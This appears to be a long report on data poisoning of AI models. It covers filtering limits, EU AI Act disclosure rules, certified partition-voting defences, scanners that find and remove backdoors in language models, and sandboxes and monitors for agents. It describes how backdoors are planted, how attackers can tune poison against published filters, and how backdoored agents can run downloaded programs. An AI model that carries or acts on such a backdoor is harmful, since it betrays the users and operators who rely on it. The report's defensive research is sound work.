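| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

An attacker can cancel out a tenfold improvement in a filter by sending ten times as many documents. The ordinary filters that Graf and colleagues tested removed about 94.5% of the comments that reached them, which would leave about 550 out of 10,000.

Using two filters in a row can work better than using one. If each catches 90% of unwanted documents and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% (0.1 × 0.1) get through. But filters trained on similar examples tend to miss the same documents, so the second adds little. A skilled attacker will look for those documents. Some developers publish their filtering software, so an attacker can test drafts on it and post only the ones that pass. The share caught could then fall close to zero, however well the filter did in earlier tests.

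Stricter filters also remove more good text. Suppose a filter catches 99% of 10,000 poisoned pages in a crawl of two billion and wrongly removes 1% of the clean ones. It deletes 20 million clean pages, and only about one deleted page in 2,000 is poisoned. Developers already discard most of a crawl, so they can tolerate the loss, but people could not review that many deletions by hand. The loss would also be uneven, because a filter that looks for malicious commands will delete many legitimate pages about computer security.

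A developer can test how well a filter works by planting harmless documents, say 300, and counting how many it removes. If it removes all 300, the developer can be 95% confident that it catches at least 99% of documents like those in the test (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.05), but the result doesn't apply to other kinds of documents. The NSA and its partners say that developers should ideally be able to provide such evidence. They call filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor" and do not prescribe a method.

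Some harmful data may contain nothing for a filter to recognise. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Anthropic, showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned, meaning that it acts against its developers' intentions. In a post on subliminal learning, Anthropic warned that filtering may fail "even in principle", because one model's traits seem to pass to another through statistical patterns rather than the text's meaning. Knowing where the data came from helps more here than filtering. The effect in Clarke and colleagues' experiment depended on both models starting with identical parameters, so a developer who knows which model wrote a dataset can avoid training a closely related model on it.

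### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act obliges developers to publish a summary of the data behind each general-purpose AI model, a legal category that includes most foundation models. It covers every stage from pretraining to the last fine-tuning, and free, open models are not exempt. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form that developers have to fill in. It asks for much more detail about some sources than others:

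| Source | What the developer has to publish |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Their names, with links |
| Pages it crawled itself | The crawlers, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images or something else |
| Other private datasets | Names if these are already public, otherwise a general description |
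| Its users' data | Which products the data came from |
| Synthetic data | The models that produced it |
| Work by paid labellers | A general description |

The form is designed mainly to help people enforce their rights, such as authors who suspect that a company copied their books. It is much less useful for finding poisoned data. The largest size category for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens", so Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro would both fall into it even though one used more than twice as much text as the other. A developer need not name a firm like Mercor unless the purchase is already public. And 250 poisoned documents could easily be on small websites outside the top 10%.

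Compliance began slowly. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026, five months after the duty took effect for new models. They found four from smaller developers but none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They also found a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, but it did not claim to be a summary under the Act.

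They graded all five against 242 criteria. The summary for Apertus, a family of Swiss models, came first with 93% for transparency, and Microsoft's document came last with 33%. Microsoft had responded to a question about whether it used public data to train the model by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. The grades measure how well a document meets the form's requirements, not how much an outsider learns from it. Bria, an image company that trains only on licensed pictures, scored 87% while revealing very little about them, because the form requires so little information about licensed data.

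The large companies had limited reason to hurry, since the European Commission's AI Office could not penalize anyone until 2 August 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The office can now fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The Commission has said the office will check whether a summary is complete but will not examine individual works in the training data.

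The Act's duties for high-risk systems address the problems of hospitals and power companies more directly. Article 10 requires training data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must document where the data came from and how people labelled and cleaned them. Article 15 requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate. If such rules had applied to Epic's first sepsis model, the company would have had to consider whether data from a few hospitals could represent the hundreds of hospitals using it.

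None of this applies yet. 第一财经's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), a Chinese report on the Act's enforcement, says the EU has postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. The later date applies to many medical devices and the earlier one to safety components of electricity networks, though an ordinary demand forecast may not count as a safety component. National authorities will do much of the enforcement. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which authority would act as their point of contact, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026.

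The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore does not require a European army's target-recognition software to be developed with representative or traceable data, and any such requirement has to come from defence contracts or national rules. If the army adapts a commercial language model, the developer must still publish a summary of the original training data, but not of any data the army added.

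### Smaller datasets and trade secrets

The surest way to keep bad data out is to accept only sources that the developer trusts, but this leaves far less text to train on. The usable public web holds perhaps 75 to 100 trillion distinct tokens. A developer who trusted 1% of it would have at most a trillion, and training on that text four times would be about as useful as training on 3.7 trillion tokens of fresh text, roughly a ninth of what DeepSeek-V4-Pro used. The loss would be worst for smaller languages and specialised subjects, where much of the text comes from forums and personal sites. Trusted sources are also attractive targets for poisoning, because developers check them less and often repeat them in training.

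Careful checking is more affordable in post-training. An expert who spends ten minutes on each of 10,000 fine-tuning examples needs about 1,700 hours, or a year of work. A large developer can easily pay for that, and a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records may be able to. But checking fine-tuning data does not remove what the model learned in pretraining, and some of the planted behaviour in the experiments survived later training on clean data.

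Disclosing training sources in detail would help both competitors and attackers. A developer's choice of sources and the proportions in which it mixes them are among its most valuable secrets, and the European Commission deliberately left the exact mix out of the form. Attackers could use a detailed list to choose which websites to buy, edit or fill with comments. But without such a list, a hospital cannot tell whether its new model learned from a source that investigators have just exposed as poisoned.

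Confidential disclosure avoids part of this conflict. The AI Act already requires developers to keep fuller technical documentation, which they must give to the AI Office on request but do not have to publish. To make such records more credible, a developer could publish a hash of its complete list of sources on the day training starts. The hash would reveal nothing about the list. If a problem with the model emerged later, an investigator could read the list in confidence and use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed it. This check would not detect sources that the developer had left off the list from the beginning.

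## Training and testing methods that tolerate bad data

Even a filter that catches 99% of poisoned documents can let enough through to plant a backdoor. Developers therefore also need defences that work when bad data gets past the filter. They can train the model so that each example has little influence, search the finished model for hidden behaviour, and restrict what it can do once deployed.

### Limiting the influence of each example

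The simplest methods come from statistics. If five patients need 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 milligrams of a drug a week, the mean and the median are both 30. One false record of 180 milligrams raises the mean to 55 but the median only to 32.5. Developers can similarly limit the influence of extreme examples in training by giving less weight to those on which the model makes very large errors, or by dropping them and training again. These methods also discount or remove real patients with unusual needs, and they do little against false records that look ordinary.

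These methods usually offer no guarantee for any particular answer. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced one that holds whatever the poisoned examples contain. The method splits the training data into *k* separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by vote.

To assign a picture to one of *k* parts, software adds up its pixel values, divides the sum by *k* and uses the remainder as the part number. With 1,000 parts, a picture whose pixels add up to 48,217 goes into part 217. If the software instead dealt the pictures out in order, one inserted picture would move all the later ones into different parts. Training must also produce the same model from the same part every time, so Levine and Feizi sort the pictures and fix the random numbers that training uses.

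An inserted picture therefore reaches only one model and can change only one vote. Suppose 1,000 models classify a photograph, and 600 vote "tank", 300 vote "truck" and 100 vote for other things. In the worst case, each inserted example turns a vote for "tank" into one for "truck", which cuts the lead by two. After 149 insertions the vote is 451 to 449, and "tank" still wins. After 150 it is a tie. The number of insertions that cannot change the result is:

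r = (n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2, rounded down

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and *t* is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. In the example, (600 − 300 − 1)/2 = 149.5, so *r* is 149. Deleting an example also changes at most one vote. Altering one counts as a deletion and an insertion, which can affect two models, so the guarantee covers only 74 altered examples.

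The developer does not need to know which examples are bad. If models trained on suspect data vote 600 to 300 on how to label a photograph, removing any 149 examples would not change the answer. This guarantee applies only to that photograph, and the answer may still be wrong for other reasons. With a vote of 510 to 480, the guarantee would cover only 14 insertions, so a cautious operator could have a person check close votes.

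### The price in accuracy and computing

Each model learns from only a small part of the data, so it makes more mistakes. Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits, small pictures of everyday objects, and traffic signs. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test pictures are still guaranteed a correct answer.

| Pictures | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
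|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Objects | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Objects | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Objects | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Digits are so easy to recognize that 3,000 models trained on 20 pictures each could outvote one another's mistakes. Objects are harder, though an ordinary network trained on all 50,000 object pictures gets well over 90% right. Adding models raises the highest possible guarantee, about *k*/2, but past a certain point the models make so many mistakes that the votes become close and the actual guarantee shrinks.

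The loss of accuracy is much smaller if an attacker can change labels but not pictures. Each model can then learn general visual features from all the pictures without their labels, and use only the labels in its own part of the data. In this version, 1,000 models classified 89.0% of the objects correctly and tolerated 392 false labels. This version would suit an army that takes its own photographs but hires outsiders to label them.

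This method would not have protected the army in the earlier example, whose corrupt labeller marked every launcher under a camouflage net as a lorry. About 54 of the 60 false labels were in the training data. A guarantee against 54 false labels takes at least 109 models that all agree, and each would have only about 16 correctly labelled launchers to learn from. None of those launchers would have been under a net, because the labeller had marked all the netted ones as lorries.

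Training a separate network on each part of the data can take less time than training one large network. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) used narrower networks for the smaller parts, since the computation a network needs grows with roughly the square of its width. On a reduced-resolution copy of ImageNet, 16 narrow networks took 2.9 hours in total to train, compared with 5.3 hours for one wide network. But all 16 must process every new picture, so classification took roughly six to eight times as long.

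Later methods improve the guarantee but don't remove the basic trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) trains each model on several smaller parts of the data that overlap with other models' parts. Another method holds a run-off vote between the leading answers. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses the networks' internal workings to calculate how much false labels could change them, instead of assuming that one false label is enough to flip a vote. Splitting the data lowers accuracy especially when the links between examples matter. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), which studies models that learn from networks of connected items, accuracy fell to just over 20% when the data was split into 100 parts.

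Other methods may not be able to tolerate much more poisoned data than voting among models does. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poison any training method can tolerate. If the conjecture is true, voting comes within a constant factor of that limit, provided each model learns as efficiently as possible from its data.

### Why language models are harder to protect this way

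Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents. To guarantee that so many poisoned documents could not change an answer, a developer would need about 500 models, trained on separate parts of the data, that all agree. If DeepSeek split its 33 trillion training tokens among 500 models, each would get 66 billion, enough for about 3.3 billion parameters by the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is nearly 500 times larger, and hundreds of small models voting together would not match its abilities.

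Votes on text are also hard to count. Two models can give the same advice in different words, and a change to one token affects all the tokens after it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore distinguishes a guarantee that an answer stays exactly the same from one that it does not become a particular harmful answer. For example, it is safe for poisoned data to change the wording of an assistant's advice on cleaning a kitchen counter, as long as it cannot make the assistant recommend mixing bleach with ammonia.

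Researchers split 50,000 fine-tuning examples among 500 copies of a billion-parameter language model, which then voted on which software tool an agent should use. For the typical test question, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 examples to force a wrong choice. A dishonest contractor who wrote 0.25% of the data would have supplied only 125. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. On one graphics processor, however, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the copies in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware.

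The guarantee is much weaker for free text. When Ghitu and Wicker split human preference ratings among 20 models, plain voting could guarantee only about the first six tokens of an answer against one poisoned example, and less than one token against nine. Voting worked better in practice than it could guarantee. When 10% of the ratings were poisoned to make models mention a chosen name, such as Tesla, the worst-case attack success rate fell from 48.9% for a single model to 5.7% for the vote.

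All the copies started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted in pretraining would be in every copy and could make them all vote for the attacker's chosen output. The method is therefore most useful for a company that trusts its foundation model but not all of its fine-tuning data.

### Why ordinary tests miss backdoors

Developers who cannot prevent poisoning have to look for its effects, but ordinary tests are poor at detecting them. An attacker wants the poisoned model to pass its tests so that somebody will use it. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) lists normal performance on clean inputs among the standard measures of a successful attack. Hu and colleagues trained poisoned agents that did as well as clean agents on ordinary tasks.

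Adding prompts to a test does little to reveal a backdoor if none of them contains the trigger. If one prompt in a million happens to contain it, a test with 100,000 prompts has a 90% chance of missing it (e^−0.1 = 0.90). Trying every possible trigger is also impractical. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token sequences, and testing them all at 1,000 a second would take about 4,000 years.

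### Searching for hidden triggers

A search becomes practical if the model's output reveals part of the trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues built a scanner at Microsoft that relies on models' tendency to memorise poisoned examples. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and the model often continues with text from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings and collects the fragments that recur most.

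The scanner then places each fragment in front of harmless questions and checks for three signs: the model gives little attention to the fragment while processing the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer differs sharply from the usual one. The scanner tests the ten most suspicious fragments and reports a backdoor if one of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence and 5 of 6 that produced insecure computer code, so it missed about one in eight overall. In most of the failures, the trigger was not on its list of candidates. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still get the same result about 5% of the time. On a public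 hub with 10,000 models, ten of them backdoored, even a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 100 false alarms and only about nine real finds.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one defence among several. The scanner needs the model's files, so customers who can only query a model over the internet cannot use it. The models it was tested on had all learned their backdoors in fine-tuning. A model that saw a few hundred poisoned documents among trillions of tokens in pretraining may have memorised them less well.

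Some backdoors are triggered by a topic or mood instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) looks for these by training a trusted public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its response to a trigger absent from those prompts. When both models process a larger set of prompts, their activity differs most near the trigger. In one model, the trigger was obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, and milder remarks about the books also produced noticeable differences.

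The method produces a ranked list of suspicious topics that a person has to read. It scored between 0.30 and 0.80 for eight backdoors, on a scale where a perfect top ten scores 1 and a random order scores about 0.02. It needs prompts reasonably close to the trigger. The researchers deliberately included a few groups of such prompts, so an investigator with no idea what to look for might do worse. Haselhorst and colleagues also found only weak signs of memorised poison in a model of their own, which suggests that Microsoft's scanner might have struggled with that model.

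Another approach is to monitor the model's internal activity while people use it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites simple detectors that recognised, with an AUROC above 0.99, when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, without being given the trigger. The researchers had planted those backdoors themselves, and an attacker who knew about the detector could train a backdoor to avoid it.

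### Removing a backdoor

Backdoors often survive further training on clean data, the obvious remedy, and that training can even activate them. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, built image models with backdoors that stayed dormant until a customer fine-tuned the models on clean data. They chose the trigger by simulating the customer's fine-tuning, trained the backdoor into the model, and then suppressed it before release. In one test, a customer fine-tuned such a model on tissue images from three hospitals and used it at a fourth. Adding the trigger changed the answer from "tumour" to "no tumour" for 72% of the tumour images.

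Six of the seven defences that Jin and colleagues tried did not reliably stop the attack, and the seventh works only on one family of models. The attacker must control the released model and have images similar to the customer's, so someone who can only post on the web could not carry out the attack. A hospital that downloads a model from an unknown source has more reason to worry, and should test the model again after fine-tuning it.

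A developer who knows a backdoor's trigger can train the model to ignore it. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, asked whether removing a known backdoor also removes unknown ones. They tested models with up to 8 billion parameters and up to eight backdoors each. To remove a backdoor, they inserted its trigger into 1% of a set of ordinary texts and trained the model to continue each text as if the trigger were not there. Training for just as long on the same kind of text without triggers did not affect the backdoors.

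In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. Developers could therefore plant and remove their own harmless backdoors in the hope of also suppressing an attacker's. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", nearly always survived the removal of other kinds. The backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents also produced a fixed command, so this method might not remove it.

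Removal can also look more successful than it is, because a backdoor often responds to more than the trigger the attacker chose. In some of Bullwinkel and colleagues' models, a fragment of the trigger was enough to activate the backdoor, and *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words could also activate one. This makes a backdoor easier to find but harder to remove. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), researchers searched image classifiers for alternative triggers and trained the classifiers to ignore them. On one standard dataset, the attack success rate stayed above 95% for three types of backdoor.

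*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) describes another hidden failure. A common backdoor removal method trains a model to stop giving the attacker's chosen answer, but the trigger may then produce a different wrong answer. If a patch that used to make the model label a tank as a truck now makes it label the tank as a bus, the measured attack success rate is zero, although the model still misidentifies the tank. Testers should therefore check whether the trigger changes the answer at all.

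Removing the part of the network responsible for a backdoor is also difficult. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that recognised a trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the response to it. Switching off certain other features suppressed the response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also cites a more specialised training method that improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. It disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. None of these methods can show that a model has no backdoors left, so a buyer who seriously doubts a model is safer replacing it.

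### Safeguards while the model is in use

Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what an agent does than to guarantee clean training data. Their agent had to download and run a program to do any harm, whatever trigger an attacker chose. A company can run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated part of a computer, and give it only the files and connections its task requires. If the sandbox can reach only the company's own servers, the download fails. Sandboxing is practical for most coding and office agents but harder for an agent that has to browse the open web, and it offers little protection if the task itself is to control important equipment.

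Software can also check each action an agent proposes before it runs, either against a list of permitted actions or with a second model that looks for dangerous ones. This works for commands, payments and drug doses, which have a recognisable form. It works less well for a coding agent that inserts a different subtle flaw into each program. If the second model was built on the same foundation model as the agent, it may have the same backdoor.

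Independent sensors help systems that measure the physical world. Suppose camera software misses 95% of launchers under nets, while radar software trained on another team's labels misses 30%. If their errors are unrelated and either one can raise the alarm, together they miss 28.5% (0.95 × 0.30). If each has a 5% false alarm rate, though, the combined rate is nearly 10%. Cars can compare camera and radar readings, and grid operators can compare a temperature feed with their own thermometers. Sensors can't measure the accuracy of a legal summary.

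Human confirmation is practical when decisions are few and people have time to think. If an agent runs 2,000 commands a day and a person spends 15 seconds checking each one, the checks take more than eight hours. Checking only the riskiest 2% takes ten minutes, but the person will see a harmful command only if the selection rules flag it as risky.

| Safeguard | Practical for | Less practical for |
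|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | Coding and office agents | Systems that control important equipment |
| Checks before actions | Commands, payments, drug doses, power station schedules | Subtle flaws in code, misleading text |
| Independent sensors | Vehicles, power grids, target recognition | Language models |
| Human confirmation | Large payments, unusual doses, choice of targets | Emergency braking, missile defence |

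Human approval does not catch launchers that the software failed to report, because a person can confirm only what the system proposes. Armed forces can prepare for such misses by practising with faulty AI, and hospitals can have doctors examine a random sample of the scans that the software marked as healthy.

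## Learning with less human data

Developers would spend less time tracing, filtering and checking data if their models needed less human data. Several methods now reduce that need considerably, but each still relies on people, often at an earlier stage or for a different task.

### Text rewritten by models

Villalobos and colleagues wrote in 2024 that synthetic data had reliably improved models only in narrow subjects such as mathematics and coding. Developers now use it in general pretraining too, often by having a model rewrite existing web pages. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* compared more than 1,000 models and found that, with large datasets, those trained on one-third rewritten and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than those trained on ordinary web text alone. Models trained only on rewritten text were no faster than those trained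 only on ordinary web text.

The style of the rewriting matters a great deal. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had a small model rewrite web pages in 12 ways. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on half rewritten and half original text, and averaged each model's scores on 12 tests.

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
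| Best ordinary web collection | 13.8 |
| Half rewritten as mathematics problems | 15.3 |
| Half rewritten as tables | 14.8 |
| Half rewritten as varied questions and answers | 14.6 |
| Half rewritten in the style of Wikipedia | 13.1 |

Larger rewriting models did not help. One with 27 billion parameters scored 14.8 on the mathematics format, against 15.3 for one with 1 billion. The tests included mathematics problems and questions about tables, so some of the gain may come from practice with those formats.

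Rewriting can also extend a collection that is too small. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, gave their models a tenth of the usually recommended amount of text. They trained a second model to rewrite this text clearly and faithfully, emphasizing material the main model had not yet learned. Whenever the main model stopped improving, they updated the rewriter and produced new versions. This was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much distinct text as repeating the originals.

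However, the rewriter had already been trained on far more text than the main model was given, and some of that knowledge may leak into the new versions. The same doubt applies to *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026), which limited the main model to 200 million tokens of web text but used Llama 3.1 as the rewriter. If Llama 3.1 was trained on as much text as Llama 3, it had about 75,000 times more than the main model. Adding 32 rewritten versions of each page had the same effect as using 1.48 times as much real text. Inserting explanations between the parts of a page, to make one very long document, raised this to 1.80 times. Further tests suggest that leaked knowledge does not explain the whole gain. The researchers could not settle the question by training a rewriter on the 200 million tokens alone, because that is too little text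 to produce a capable one.

### Spending computing power instead

Developers with plenty of computing power can also improve the training itself. In 2025, Kim and colleagues trained models on the same amount of text and found that the best setting for weight decay, a standard way to limit overfitting, was up to 30 times stronger than usual. Larger models kept improving with this setting, but the researchers projected that a single model's loss would approach 3.43 however large it became. Averaging the predictions of three 300-million-parameter models gave a loss below 3.43.

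A likely reason is that each model picks up different useful patterns from the same text. Running many models for every answer takes a lot of computation, so the researchers trained one small model to imitate eight. The small model kept 83% of the benefit at an eighth of their combined size. This method needs no outside rewriter, but every fact still comes from the original human text.

Fivefold savings don't postpone a shortage for long if demand keeps growing. With datasets growing 2.5-fold a year, making each token worth five would delay the date when text runs out by ln(5)/ln(2.5) years, or about 21 months. The smaller gain of 1.80 times would delay it by about eight months. Such gains also may not hold for the largest models, since these experiments used models with at most 2 billion parameters. The savings are more valuable for a small language or a specialised subject, where the supply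 of text is nearly fixed.

### False claims survive rewriting

Rewriting also removes some kinds of poisoned text more reliably than others. In the tests by Graf and colleagues, it removed nearly all strings of random characters but kept 65.3% of planted claims. Other documents were meant to teach a model to answer harmful requests when a prompt contains a trigger. The harmful answer survived in 70.0% of them, but the trigger in only 6.7%. A backdoor needs both, so rewriting would protect fairly well against this one, though a trigger made of ordinary words might survive more often.

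Developers who keep many rewritten versions of each page could also multiply a false claim. If they made 32 versions and 65.3% kept the claim, 12 poisoned pages would become about 250. These would probably influence a model less than 250 independent pages would, because they repeat the same content. Training the rewriter to be faithful, as Yu and Xiong did, doesn't help, since a faithful rewriter would keep the false claim.

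### Simulators

A simulator can produce labelled pictures cheaply because the software placed every object in the scene, so it already has the correct labels. It can also simulate crashes and missile launches that would be too dangerous to film. People still have to design the vehicles, streets and sensors, and decide what can happen in the simulation.

Models trained on simulated pictures often do worse on real ones because the simulation differs from reality. Adding more simulated pictures does not remove those differences. One remedy is domain randomisation, in which developers vary colours, textures and lighting so widely that the real world looks like another variation. In 2017 Josh Tobin and colleagues used it to train a network entirely on simulated pictures, and the network located real objects on a table to within about 1.5 centimetres. The method covers only the features that developers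 think to vary.

Driving simulators also have to reproduce how people behave. If developers replay a recorded scene and the simulated car brakes earlier than the real one did, the recorded car behind cannot react and runs into it. Developers therefore train models of other drivers on recordings of real traffic, but these contain few emergencies, so data on dangerous moments is still scarce.

*Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR* (Inkawhich and colleagues, 2021) trained military radar classifiers only on computer-generated images and tested them on real ones. Their accuracy exceeded 95% after several improvements to the training. But the simulated images came from detailed digital models of the same vehicles shown in the real images. An army that has only a few blurred photographs of an enemy's new launcher has to guess its shape and materials. It would also leave a new camouflage net out of the simulation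 unless someone knew about the net or imagined it.

### Borrowing from other tasks and choosing what to label

Transfer learning takes a model trained on a task with plenty of data and fine-tunes it on a task with little. In 2017 Andre Esteva and colleagues took a network trained on 1.28 million everyday photographs and fine-tuned it on about 129,000 pictures of skin disease. It matched dermatologists at telling cancers from harmless growths. The benefit can be small when the new task is very different from the original and already has plenty of data. *Transfusion* (Raghu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) found that starting from everyday photographs barely improved accuracy on large collections of eye images and chest X-rays. People still have to supply both datasets, and a backdoor in the original model may carry over to the new task.

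Developers can also use fewer labels by choosing which examples people label, a method called active learning. Suppose 1,000 radar recordings differ only in signal strength, and every recording above some unknown strength comes from a launcher. If an expert always labels the recording in the middle of the uncertain range, each answer halves that range. Ten labels are enough to find the boundary, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

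Real data are rarely so orderly, but the savings can still be large. In August 2025 Markus Krause and Nancy Chang of Google described a system for finding problematic advertisements that needed fewer than 500 labels instead of 100,000. Its answers also agreed more closely with experts' answers. Part of that gain came from using labels from experts instead of crowdworkers, rather than from the choice of examples.

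With fewer labels, each one matters more, so an attacker can do more harm with each one they corrupt. In the radar example, a single false answer would send the search into the wrong half of the range. Active learning can also miss systematic errors, because the software usually picks the examples the model is least certain about. The poisoned model in the earlier military example confidently classified launchers under nets as lorries, so the software would probably not have picked them for labelling.

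### Rewards from automatic checks

With verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem several times, and a program gives each attempt 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes attempts that scored above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

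The model therefore needs some skill before this training can begin. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts will include a success less than 1% of the time. Language models get their initial skill from pretraining, which still relies mostly on human text.

Programs can learn board games without human data because even random play eventually finishes a game, and the rules determine the result. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from about 30 million positions in human games. Its successor AlphaZero began with only the rules and learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess program, it won 155 games and lost six.

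In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a model trained on problems with known answers but without worked solutions to imitate. During this training, its score on a hard American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. People had still written its pretraining text and most of the problems.

A proof checker such as Lean can verify a proof without a known answer, because it checks every step in a formal language. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, was trained on about a million problems that another model had translated from ordinary mathematical language into a formal one.

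### Models that set their own tasks

A developer can also have the model write the problems. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both set and solved small programming puzzles. The model wrote a program and an input, and Python ran the program on that input to find the correct output. Depending on the kind of puzzle, the model then had to predict the output, find an input that produced a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples, and Python checked every answer.

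The model also earns a reward for setting problems of the right difficulty. If a share *s* of its attempts at a problem succeed, the reward for setting that problem is 1 − *s*, or zero if *s* is 0 or 1. For example, a problem that it solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875.

After this training, the average score of a 7-billion-parameter coding model on programming and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-selected problems scored 48.6. The mathematics score rose most, from 23.9 to 39.1, although the model had practised only on programs. The method worked less well on Llama 3.1 8B, which gained 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from training on human-selected problems. The "zero" in the title refers only to the practice problems, since the models had already learned from trillions of tokens and people had designed Python.

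Practice with Python alone cannot teach a model what programmers have learned from large projects. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, therefore had a model practise on real software. The model first works out how to run a project's tests, then breaks the project by removing code or undoing old improvements, and weakens the tests so that they no longer catch the fault. Automated checks confirm that the fault is real and that every changed file contributes to it. The same model then has to repair the program, using the missing tests as a description of what it should do. Failed repairs become new, more complicated tasks.

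The model's score rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on the newer SWE-bench Pro. It stayed ahead of a version trained on the same projects with human-written fault reports and tests. Leaked answers probably do not explain this lead, since both versions started from the same model. When the researchers simply asked the model to insert faults, it mostly made trivial one-line changes. It learned most when it also drew on past edits that human programmers had made to the projects.

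Other systems use more human work or a weaker check. *SWE-growth* (2026) uses bugs that developers have already fixed to learn how to create new ones, and compares its student model with a fixed teacher model. *SCOPE* (2026) extends the use of tasks that a model sets for itself to research and writing, where the model grades its own answers with a checklist. It reports gains of up to 13.8 points on short factual questions.

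| System | What checks the answers | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The rules of the game | The rules |
| Zhao and colleagues | Python | Pretraining text, Python |
| Wei and colleagues | Software tests | Pretraining text, whole software projects and their edit history |
| *SWE-growth* | Software tests | Pretraining text, repaired faults and the developers' repairs |
| *SCOPE* | The model itself, with a checklist | Pretraining text |

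Models trained on their own labels do not improve indefinitely. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained a 7-billion-parameter model on answers it had labelled itself. Its average score on mathematics tests rose from 45.3 to 50.6 in three rounds, but further rounds helped little or lowered the score. The researchers attribute this to accumulated errors in the labels, which exact checks would have caught.

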